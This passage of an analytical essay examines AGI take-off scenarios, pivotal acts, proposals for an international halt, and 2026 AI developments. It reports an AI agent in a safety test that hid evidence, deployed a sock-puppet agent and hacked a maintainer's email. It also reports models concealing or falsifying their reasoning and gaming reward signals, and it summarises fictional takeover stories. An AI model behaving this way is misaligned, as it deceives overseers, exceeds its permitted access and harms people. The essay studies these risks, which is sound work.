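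After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast. He now expected the first group or groups with AGI to see the danger of letting it spread and to attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, offer to share the benefits of their AGI, and use it to enforce the ban with as little force as possible, which is still Yudkowsky's second step but with more diplomacy.

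### MIRI's turn to an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, came to favour a moratorium that would start before anyone had AGI. It had spent most of its history on the technical side of the problem. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI.

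This changed in 2023 because MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader began by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday. This fits Critch's view that outsiders can be persuaded. Critch later urged anyone who had given up on convincing some group to reconsider, arguing that people become more open to such arguments as technology gets scarier.

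MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described the new priority as public communication and policy, with the aim of stopping the most advanced AI development "for a very long time". In effect, MIRI was now working for the exception that Yudkowsky had allowed in 2022. Bourgon still thought efforts to stop development were very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. One colleague disagreed and wanted MIRI to concentrate on research that could support safety standards. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

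*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's governance team, compares a halt with three other courses of action and rates the risks of each.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | high | high | medium | medium |
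| States deter one another by threatening sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The national project is the closest to the single-system scenario. The US government would race to build advanced AI and use it to establish sole control over AI development everywhere. The agenda lists seven things the government would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping the AI under control, turning the lead into a decisive advantage and preventing a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each, its chance of succeeding at all seven would be about 21 per cent.

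The team wants governments to prepare for the halt by first building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI work whenever they decide to. The halt might have to last for decades. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the low ones apply to a halt that works. The team admits that a halt would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy. A failed attempt would leave the world on one of the other three courses.

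### Whether a halt avoids the dilemma

A halt avoids the most dangerous part of a pivotal act, because nobody has to rely on an AI that could kill everyone to stop other developers. It also doesn't require a leading developer, and states can negotiate it openly. If it holds, it postpones the first critical try.

A treaty does not remove the need for force. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch still apply, since someone has to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about a country that refuses. Arbital lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal event. A treaty would shift the decision to stop others from a company to a group of states. States have more legitimacy and more ways to bargain, but a confrontation between nuclear powers could do far more damage than one between companies.

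A halt would also still be limited in time, because developers need fewer chips to reach a given level as methods improve, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller computers. In the review, lc argues that serious governments could still hold AI back for more than two years, because building and running the most advanced models takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had meant a far longer period, in which some small country would eventually build advanced AI. Both may be right, in which case a halt would delay advanced AI without giving permanent safety. A secret project that made a sudden jump with modest hardware could end the halt much sooner.

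Someone must also decide when to end the halt. Bourgon acknowledges that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. Soares has suggested that researchers could use the time to enhance human intelligence, and Yudkowsky agrees that smarter people should then work on alignment. Whoever does this work will still face a first critical try, but they will be better prepared and may not have a rival six months behind them.

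## 2023 to 2026: How AI development compares with the scenario's assumptions

The time available to negotiate a halt or stop a rival depends on how AI develops. Since 2023, companies have built general-purpose AI systems that write software, do research and work for long periods without help. Developments so far bear on each of the scenario's six assumptions.

### A sudden jump

Google DeepMind's plan for building AGI safely relies on AI abilities not making a very large jump. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this assumption approximate continuity. They expect general abilities to rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, so that developers can test each generation and correct their methods before the next. They think a single step from chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete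 would very probably bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

They give four reasons to expect continuity:

- Large jumps are rare where many people are trying hard to improve the same thing. The work splits into many streams, and a leap in one leaves the others holding up the whole.
- Broad test scores have been fairly predictable. One group forecast a model's average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model itself.
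- Narrow skills sometimes jump, but hardly ever from guesswork to over 90 per cent in one step. In two of the few known cases, developers had increased the computing power about tenfold or more.
- Thresholds, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once, are common in other technologies too, where large jumps are still rare.

Some apparent jumps in AI ability depend on how performance is measured. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. An AI that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will complete the task about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent about 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. Scoring each step separately would show smoother progress, but Shah and colleagues concede that this is of limited reassurance, because people often care about the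 whole task.

They also measure continuity against inputs such as research effort, rather than against calendar time. Once AI does machine-learning research as well as experts do, research effort could soar. They see a significant chance that progress would then jump over time, though it would still look smooth relative to effort. They propose having AI do much of the safety work too, so that safety work speeds up at the same rate. This helps a developer whose AI is already trustworthy enough to do that work. It gives rivals and governments no extra time, and they might find this continuous take-off as abrupt as the one in the scenario.

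The clearest recent jump is in hacking. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses an index that combines about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws. It puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

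A seven-month jump is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it reports a discontinuity, but the trend is steep. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a seven-month jump would multiply capabilities by about 3.4, and a 13-month jump by 9.5. These figures are rough because Epoch AI and the British government measure different things.

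Mythos also stood out on whole attacks, where one failed step can spoil the rest. It completed a simulated break-in called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which built the simulation, called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find new flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked software project, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

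Observers disagree about whether Mythos broke the trend in general ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam analysed the question and found that Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend of the whole industry. Earlier Claude models had trailed OpenAI's, and Mythos was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

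The evidence so far supports Shah and colleagues on general ability and shows a moderate jump in one important skill. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, adds that a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical effect. He also thinks society's response should depend on what the model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models.

### One leading system

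In November 2026 the best public models were about equally capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's general index and trailed it by three points on another index. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, soon joined Mythos far above the earlier trend in hacking ability.

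Models that anyone can download are further behind. Epoch AI cites an estimate that one of them, GLM 5.2, was about as good at hacking as Claude models released four to seven months earlier. IAPS, a think tank, reports that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

All these figures describe released models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the gap between the two companies' internal models is larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones. But a large difference between internal and public models does not by itself produce a single leader, since at least two companies reportedly have such internal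 models.

### A wide and usable lead

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the reasoning of guests on a technology podcast and found this premise in his argument that catastrophic risks are manageable. Gaps of a few months between leading developers support his view, as long as the pace of progress stays roughly the same. However, the scenario only requires a lead that lasts long enough for the leader to use it.

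*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which a century of progress happens in a decade. At that pace, seven months would bring about as much progress as six years did at the old rate. For seven months to bring the thirty years' worth that Kokotajlo guessed was once enough for domination, progress would have to be about fifty times faster than before.

Mythos is a small example of a lead that its owner could use. For a time Anthropic could break into much of the world's most important software, apparently better than other companies could. This was far from a decisive strategic advantage, since hacking alone does not defeat armies or build factories. The advantage also shrank as software companies fixed the flaws in their products, a process Anthropic chose to speed up.

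A leading developer can also lose its lead through theft. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion because security at the leading companies is too weak. The thief would then share the lead without having made any of the discoveries. The original developer would also find it harder to slow down, since doing so would no longer hold back everyone else.

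### Secrecy until late

In *Life 3.0*, the Omega Team hid its machine from everyone for years. Anthropic only partly tried to keep Mythos secret until its launch, and it did not succeed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March, nine days before the announcement, that the company was privately warning senior officials about the model. By then Fortune magazine had obtained an unpublished company post that described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In November, Mills learned of the stronger models from the companies' own staff, among others.

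So outsiders find out that such models exist. They know much less about how strong the models are, and least about how much of the companies' research AI is now doing. Sarma and colleagues consider this share the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible jumps. They suggest that planners should rethink any forecast of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The companies can best measure the share, but each has reason to keep it private because publishing it could help competitors or invite regulation. Without their figures, outsiders must guess the share from indirect signs.

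A take-off could begin without anyone outside the company knowing, even though journalists write about AI companies every day. This secrecy is weaker than the classic scenario assumes, and it would matter most if the dangerous stage lasted only a few months.

### Little chance to correct mistakes

Smaller failures have already happened, although the scenario assumes that no series of them precedes the take-off. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

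*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described another case, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

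This is close to the early, failed deception that Adamczewski expected in 2019, and it is evidence against the prediction that a treacherous turn would come without warning. But a warning helps only if developers can act on it. According to Mills's sources, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models.

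Developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this method, one of the main ways to catch deception, is also getting less reliable. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it. If this continues, developers could see fewer failures because the models have become better at hiding them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible. Koçak and colleagues find that one of his main disagreements with LeCun is over whether people can recover from failures. LeCun argues that every breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure leaves no second chance. The incidents so far were all recoverable, as both men would expect of AI that cannot yet take over.

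### One moment of deployment

Anthropic released Mythos in stages. It first warned officials, then gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it released Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict access to hacking abilities at this level.

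The scenario is a fair guide here, because a staged release like this depends on having a lead over rivals. If a rival had published an equally capable model in April, withholding Mythos would have protected very little.

By November, employees at both companies were debating whether to release their strongest future models. Some favoured keeping them inside the company and selling products that use their abilities, for example in science and business. This is roughly how the Omega Team makes its money. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models behind the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. If an AI can do serious harm while its developers are still testing it, the most important decision may come when they train it or connect it to other computers, long before they discuss releasing it.

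### Estimates of the feedback from AI research

Self-improvement is the most likely way for a fairly smooth process to become sudden, though it is not one of the six assumptions. Economists have tried to estimate r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This quantity resembles Yudkowsky's return on cognitive reinvestment.

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If r is above 1, the next doubling comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, it comes later. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

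| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 10 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | just over 3 years |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Shah and colleagues report the most detailed estimates, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and others. For chess programs, r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too poor to rule out a lower figure. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the number of chips fixed, which biases them downward.

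Feedback within this range could be very important without producing the days-long take-off that Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered. A take-off that fast would require a very short first doubling. However, r describes only improvements in software, and companies also keep adding chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to run AI models falls about tenfold each year, while the hardware available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together these allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year, against about 4 per cent for human research effort. If AI now did one hundredth as much research as people, total effort would rise by 28 per cent in the first year, nearly sixfold in the second and more than twentyfold in the third.

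That estimate extrapolates trends that may not last, and progress does not increase in proportion to effort. It also includes the AI systems of every developer. A loop of this kind would accelerate the whole industry, as Hanson expected, unless one company's part of it grew much faster than the others'.

By late 2026 many forecasters thought that the feedback loop in AI research had begun to matter. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how people revised their forecasts after METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report on the acceleration of AI research. It also lists many sceptics. In a debate hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation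 was 2040.

Some of the doubt comes from people who use AI at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI every day and sees no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But this weakness may not prevent them from doing most AI research, which is mostly digital work with results that are comparatively easy to test.

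### Byrnes's case that the jump is still to come

All this evidence comes from large language models, and Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, does not think they will lead to superintelligence. He argued in 2025 that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain's cortex, which researchers have yet to discover. Once they do, he thinks getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and he contrasts this with an estimate of millions of person-years for the language-model route.

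Thirty people could do thirty person-years of work in a year. Byrnes estimates the calendar time at up to two years, and thinks a single training run might even cross the whole range within a week. He expects a human-level system of this kind to run on about one gaming computer's graphics chip, and to need no more than that for training.

Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like AI would learn differently from a language model. Language models reach human-level skills quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player, and only a little more to go far beyond it. By the same reasoning, once a brain-like AI was good enough to impress anyone, it would need little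 more work to far surpass humans.

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous computers long before it worked well on a small one. He expects that someone would use the method on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A simple idea can also take years to develop. He wrote that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in thirty pages, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

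He also questioned the example from board games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Based on how AlphaZero improved with more computing power, he estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman level would take 30 to 300 times as much. Developers can buy that much, but their systems would probably pass through useful intermediate levels on the way.

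Byrnes answered that adding imitation to a brain-like AI might hinder it, just as repeating phrases without understanding them would hinder a student. He argued that few people would notice the new method until it did something that language models could not. This is a good explanation of why its early stages might attract little attention, but a weaker one of why the later stages would be so short. On this point, Greenblatt objects that early versions would probably use computing power far less efficiently than the brain does, and that closing the gap would take time.

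Nobody can test the argument on existing systems, because it concerns an undiscovered method. It would be refuted only if language models reached superintelligence. Recent progress in language models may even bring the discovery of that method closer. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that people had failed to solve for unknown reasons, and Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof produced with an unreleased Claude model. An AI that can do this might also find a better learning algorithm.

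Even if Byrnes is right about the jump, it might not leave one developer in charge. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. The first group would need to keep its method secret, or use its system quickly to stop the others.

### Sable and the search for its discontinuity

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a different kind of jump. A company called Galvanic builds Sable, an AI that thinks in a form people cannot read and performs better the more chips it uses. One night the company runs it on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable realises it has aims of its own and hides them. Once customers are using it, it escapes, obtains money and gets people to work for it. Later it spreads a virus that causes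 cancer, and the survivors give AI more and more computers in the hope of a cure.

The overnight run is the most obvious jump. Much of what follows requires only an AI that can deceive its developers the first time it seriously tries, which is less than superintelligence. The story is therefore closer to a gradual take-off than Yudkowsky's early work, in which the intelligence explosion comes first.

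Several reviewers still thought that the book's argument depended on a jump it had not justified. The online forum discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections. The writer Scott Alexander thought that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Clara Collier, a magazine editor, wrote that their case assumes that today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that work on it now is irrelevant.

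The philosopher Will MacAskill complained that the book skips the most important period, between current models and strong superintelligence. He proposed that people first align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, so that they would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. This works only if each AI is honest enough to help with its successor, since one that hid its aims could pass them on.

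Yudkowsky answered that there would still be a first critical try, however smoothly capability grew. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that people defending the book kept switching between saying that something would happen and saying that it would happen even if progress were gradual. He argued that if progress is gradual, developers who look hard enough might find the same problems in weaker models.

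A participant in the discussion compared the danger to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas. A part can deteriorate gradually and still fail suddenly. Another participant replied that this shows only that a sudden failure is possible, whereas the book claims that disaster is almost certain. That seems right, and the incidents of 2026 do not settle the matter. They show that some models deceive people, which was more speculative when the book came out, but people caught the deception in those incidents.

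### Christiano's warning

A person can reject most of Yudkowsky's picture and still expect disaster. Christiano, who made the best-known case for continuous progress in 2018, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him explaining that a takeover would mean AI systems pursuing their own goals were in charge, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

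He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

None of this requires the kind of jump he argued against in 2018. He already expected the last stretch to be very fast, and he now fears that developers will lose control during it. Training rewards models for scoring well, which is different from pursuing what people want, and models are learning to exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers may not notice problems in time, and if their systems or methods have leaked, slowing down will put them at a disadvantage.

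Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He thinks better grading of their work will help with the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of working. The plan is largely to hope that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

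## Why analysts who expect gradual progress still use the scenario

Christiano's warning does not depend on a sudden jump or a single winner. Several analysts who share his expectation of gradual progress still write about one company that builds one AI and then decides whether to release it. They use the single-system scenario as a limiting case, in which one actor makes one decision at one moment, with no second try. Physicists similarly calculate how fast an object would fall without air. The answer is nearly right for a hammer but badly wrong for a feather, so anyone who uses such a simplification needs to know how much it matters what it leaves out.

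### The reasons they give

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Magma rewards Alex for doing well on a wide range of tasks, and people judge much of the work. In the laboratory, Alex learns that it sometimes gets more reward by telling its judges what they want to hear. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. The copies soon change the world so much that people can no longer check what the copies are doing. Taking control of the rewards then becomes a better strategy than pleasing the judges.

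Cotra says plainly that this is "not my mainline picture". She simplified it in four ways:

- Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run.
- Alex stays on Magma's own computers until a definite moment of deployment.
- Earlier AI has not yet sped up research or the economy.
- Alex is a single general scientist, with no specialised models working alongside it.

She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of continuous training with no clear line between the laboratory and the world. She used the simple case because it made the argument much easier to explain, and because she thought the argument would broadly apply to likelier cases too. She also wanted to reach some machine-learning researchers who thought the simple case much more likely than she did but the danger much smaller. If she could change their minds about the danger in that case, she and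 the researchers would have less left to disagree about.

Bostrom (2026) gives a similar reason in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He accepts that there may be no specific moment of launch, only many small advances and deployments by different people. But he thinks the underlying considerations are easier to see in a model with one launch, and that they should carry over to more complicated cases.

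Neither of them proves that the conclusions carry over. Another reason to use the scenario, which they do not state but which fits how they use it, is that it makes hard choices unavoidable. A real developer can postpone such a choice, share it with others or make it a little at a time, but a developer with one irreversible launch has to decide, alone and all at once, how much risk to accept and for what.

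Analysts also use the scenario because the alternatives are hard to analyse. In the comments on *The problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant considers a three-year period in which people work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrives. He thinks this period makes the chance of an AI takeover "way more complicated to analyze" and, by his own estimate, about three times lower. Another doubts that anyone can model the period with much confidence. Both may be right, which would be a problem for analysts who use the simpler scenario, because it omits a period that is hard to model but greatly changes the estimate. For example, a 60 per cent chance of takeover without the three years would fall to 20 per cent with them.

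### A launch with a rival close behind

An invented example shows what the simple case is good for. A developer could launch its AGI today with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Six more months of work would cut this to 10 per cent. But a less careful rival, whose AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, might launch first. Suppose that only the first launch matters, and let q be the chance that the rival gets there during the six months. Then

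risk of waiting = 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.1 + 0.3q

This is below 20 per cent only if q is below one third. In general, waiting is safer if

q < (risk now − risk later) ÷ (rival's risk − risk later)

Whether waiting is safer depends heavily on how dangerous the developer believes its rival to be. If the rival's risk is 25 per cent, waiting is safer as long as q is below two thirds. If the risk is 70 per cent, q has to be below one sixth. If the rival is no more dangerous than the developer is today, waiting is always at least as safe. A developer that overestimates its rival's carelessness will therefore launch too early, sincerely believing that it is protecting everyone.

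So far the developer cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. If it also values a rival's success only half as much as its own, the threshold for q falls from one third to one sixth, for the same reason that enmity makes teams less careful in *Racing to the Precipice*.

If there is no rival, q is zero and the developer should wait. A secure lead would therefore remove the conflict between speed and care, unless waiting has some other disadvantage. In the single-system scenario, the conflict arises because the leader fears that its lead is temporary.

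### Ten small releases

Now let the developer release its AGI in ten steps. The 20 per cent is the chance that the AGI has a dangerous flaw. The first nine steps are small enough for people to recover from anything that goes wrong, and if one of them exposes the flaw, the developer fixes it. If each step has a chance d of exposing the flaw, the risk of catastrophe is

0.2 × (1 − d)^9

The last column of the table assumes that the ten steps take as long as the six months of extra work, during which the rival could again launch first.

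| Chance that a step exposes the flaw | Risk of catastrophe with no rival | Staged release is safer than launching now if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 46% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 27% |
| 0% | 20% | never |

Small releases are much safer than six months of private work if the flaw appears fairly often. If it stays hidden until the last step, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the releases achieve nothing and give the rival time. The developer now has to work out whether early failures would reveal the flaw that matters, instead of choosing a date.

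If the rival also releases its AGI in ten steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposing a problem, and fixes what it finds, its risk falls from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. Who finishes first then matters little, and the pressure to hurry mostly disappears. This is the best case for gradual deployment, and it requires both developers to stop when they find a problem.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

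In Bostrom's timing paper, the cost of waiting comes from ordinary deaths instead of a rival. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

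(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which allows a risk of up to 97 per cent. The huge figure comes from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The more interesting question is how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which the risk falls. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below for an initial risk of 20 per cent.

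| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast. The best delay also depends on how people value the future. Counting each year as worth 3 per cent less than the one before lengthens it from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again.

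Bostrom then separates the time before AGI exists from the pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. In many of the settings he considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. This advice relies on a clear line between building and deploying. If companies train each model partly on its predecessors' experience in the world, as Cotra expected, it is hard to say when the pause should start.

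A later version of the model adds safety tests. The developer does not know its system's risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, so the expected risk starts at 50 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Even before any safety improvements, one pass lowers the expected risk to about 20 per cent and a second to about 12, while one failure raises it to about 80. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date. This is close to the staged release in the invented example and has the same weakness, because if an AI can recognise a test and pass it deliberately, its failure rate would not reflect its risk.

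Two changes to the model show how much of it carries over to a gradual world with several developers. The first adds a rival that has about a 10 per cent chance of launching in any year and whose AGI carries a 40 per cent risk. If safety work halves the developer's own risk every year, adding the rival reduces the best delay from 2.6 years to about 1.3 years. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, the developer should launch at once. The second change assumes that weaker AI has already halved the death rate, so fewer people die during a delay. With no rival and the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems are unlikely to reduce deaths that quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

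Bostrom's footnote is therefore right about the structure, because whoever decides, in however many steps, still has to weigh the harm of a delay against the safety it adds. The dates do not carry over, since modest changes in the surrounding conditions can move them by years. Bostrom doesn't present them as recommendations. The paper considers only the interests of people already alive, and the interests of future generations could justify a much longer wait.

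### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The launch examples concern speed and care, but earlier versions of the scenario contain other conflicts. The Omega Team had to choose between using Prometheus and confining it, and between secrecy and the consent of the people the team would govern. Yudkowsky and Critch disagreed over whether a leading developer should act alone to stop the rest. One can test which of these conflicts depend on the classic scenario by removing discontinuity, concentration and secrecy from it one at a time.

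Suppose first that progress is gradual, but one developer is still far ahead and works in secret. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside reconstruction of the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy, argues that gradual progress lets each model help align the next, lets governments regulate systems they have already seen, and lets people learn to live with AI. It also argues that a month during the take-off is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. It concedes that a slow take-off probably puts powerful models in more hands, so relaxing the assumption of a sudden take-off tends to weaken the assumption of a single leader. A commenter adds that nobody can simply choose a slow take-off, because the speed depends largely on how the technology works.

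In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) argues that a sudden take-off could be less disruptive than a gradual one. The speed of a take-off is how fast the AI becomes more intelligent, which may differ from how fast it changes the world. A well-designed AI that quickly became very intelligent would act with more knowledge and care than one that stayed mediocre for years. This holds if the design is right, but people want a gradual take-off mainly because the design might be wrong.

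The next case keeps the sudden jump but has several developers make it at the same time. Each has to fear the others, so the pressure to launch increases. A company that confines its AI will lose customers to one that does not. No developer can easily shut down the rest, so it would have to bargain with them or go to war to stop them.

Finally, suppose a single developer makes a sudden jump in full view of the public. People can ask about the developer's aims and demand a say, which removes much of the problem of consent. But the AI is no easier to confine, and the publicity also helps thieves and saboteurs find it.

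| Conflict | Progress is gradual | Several developers are level | The work is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and care | weaker while the lead is long | stronger | remains while rivals are close |
| Use and confinement | remains, with less at stake in each release | stronger | remains |
| Secrecy and legitimacy | remains | remains, and developers hide from one another too | mostly disappears |
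| Acting alone and restraint | remains if the lead becomes decisive | becomes a bargaining problem | remains, though governments may take over the decision |

The conflict between using a system and confining it is the most robust. Anthropic faced it with Mythos in 2026, although its lead was short and the model was not superintelligent. The conflict between acting alone and showing restraint depends most on the size of the lead, because it arises only if a developer is far enough ahead to stop everyone else. The classic scenario's value as a guide to that choice therefore depends on whether gradual progress can produce such a lead.

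### A decisive lead without a jump

AI Impacts thinks a decisive lead arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the likelier a discontinuity is, the more important it considers planning for such a lead. On this view, an analyst who expects smooth progress should spend little time on what a dominant developer ought to do.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a dominant developer could emerge even if progress is gradual. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or its AI, would be able to take over the world even if the future resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. He compared countries using the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about nine games in ten. He estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thought no country conquered the world in that period because several advanced powers stayed close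 in strength and held one another back.

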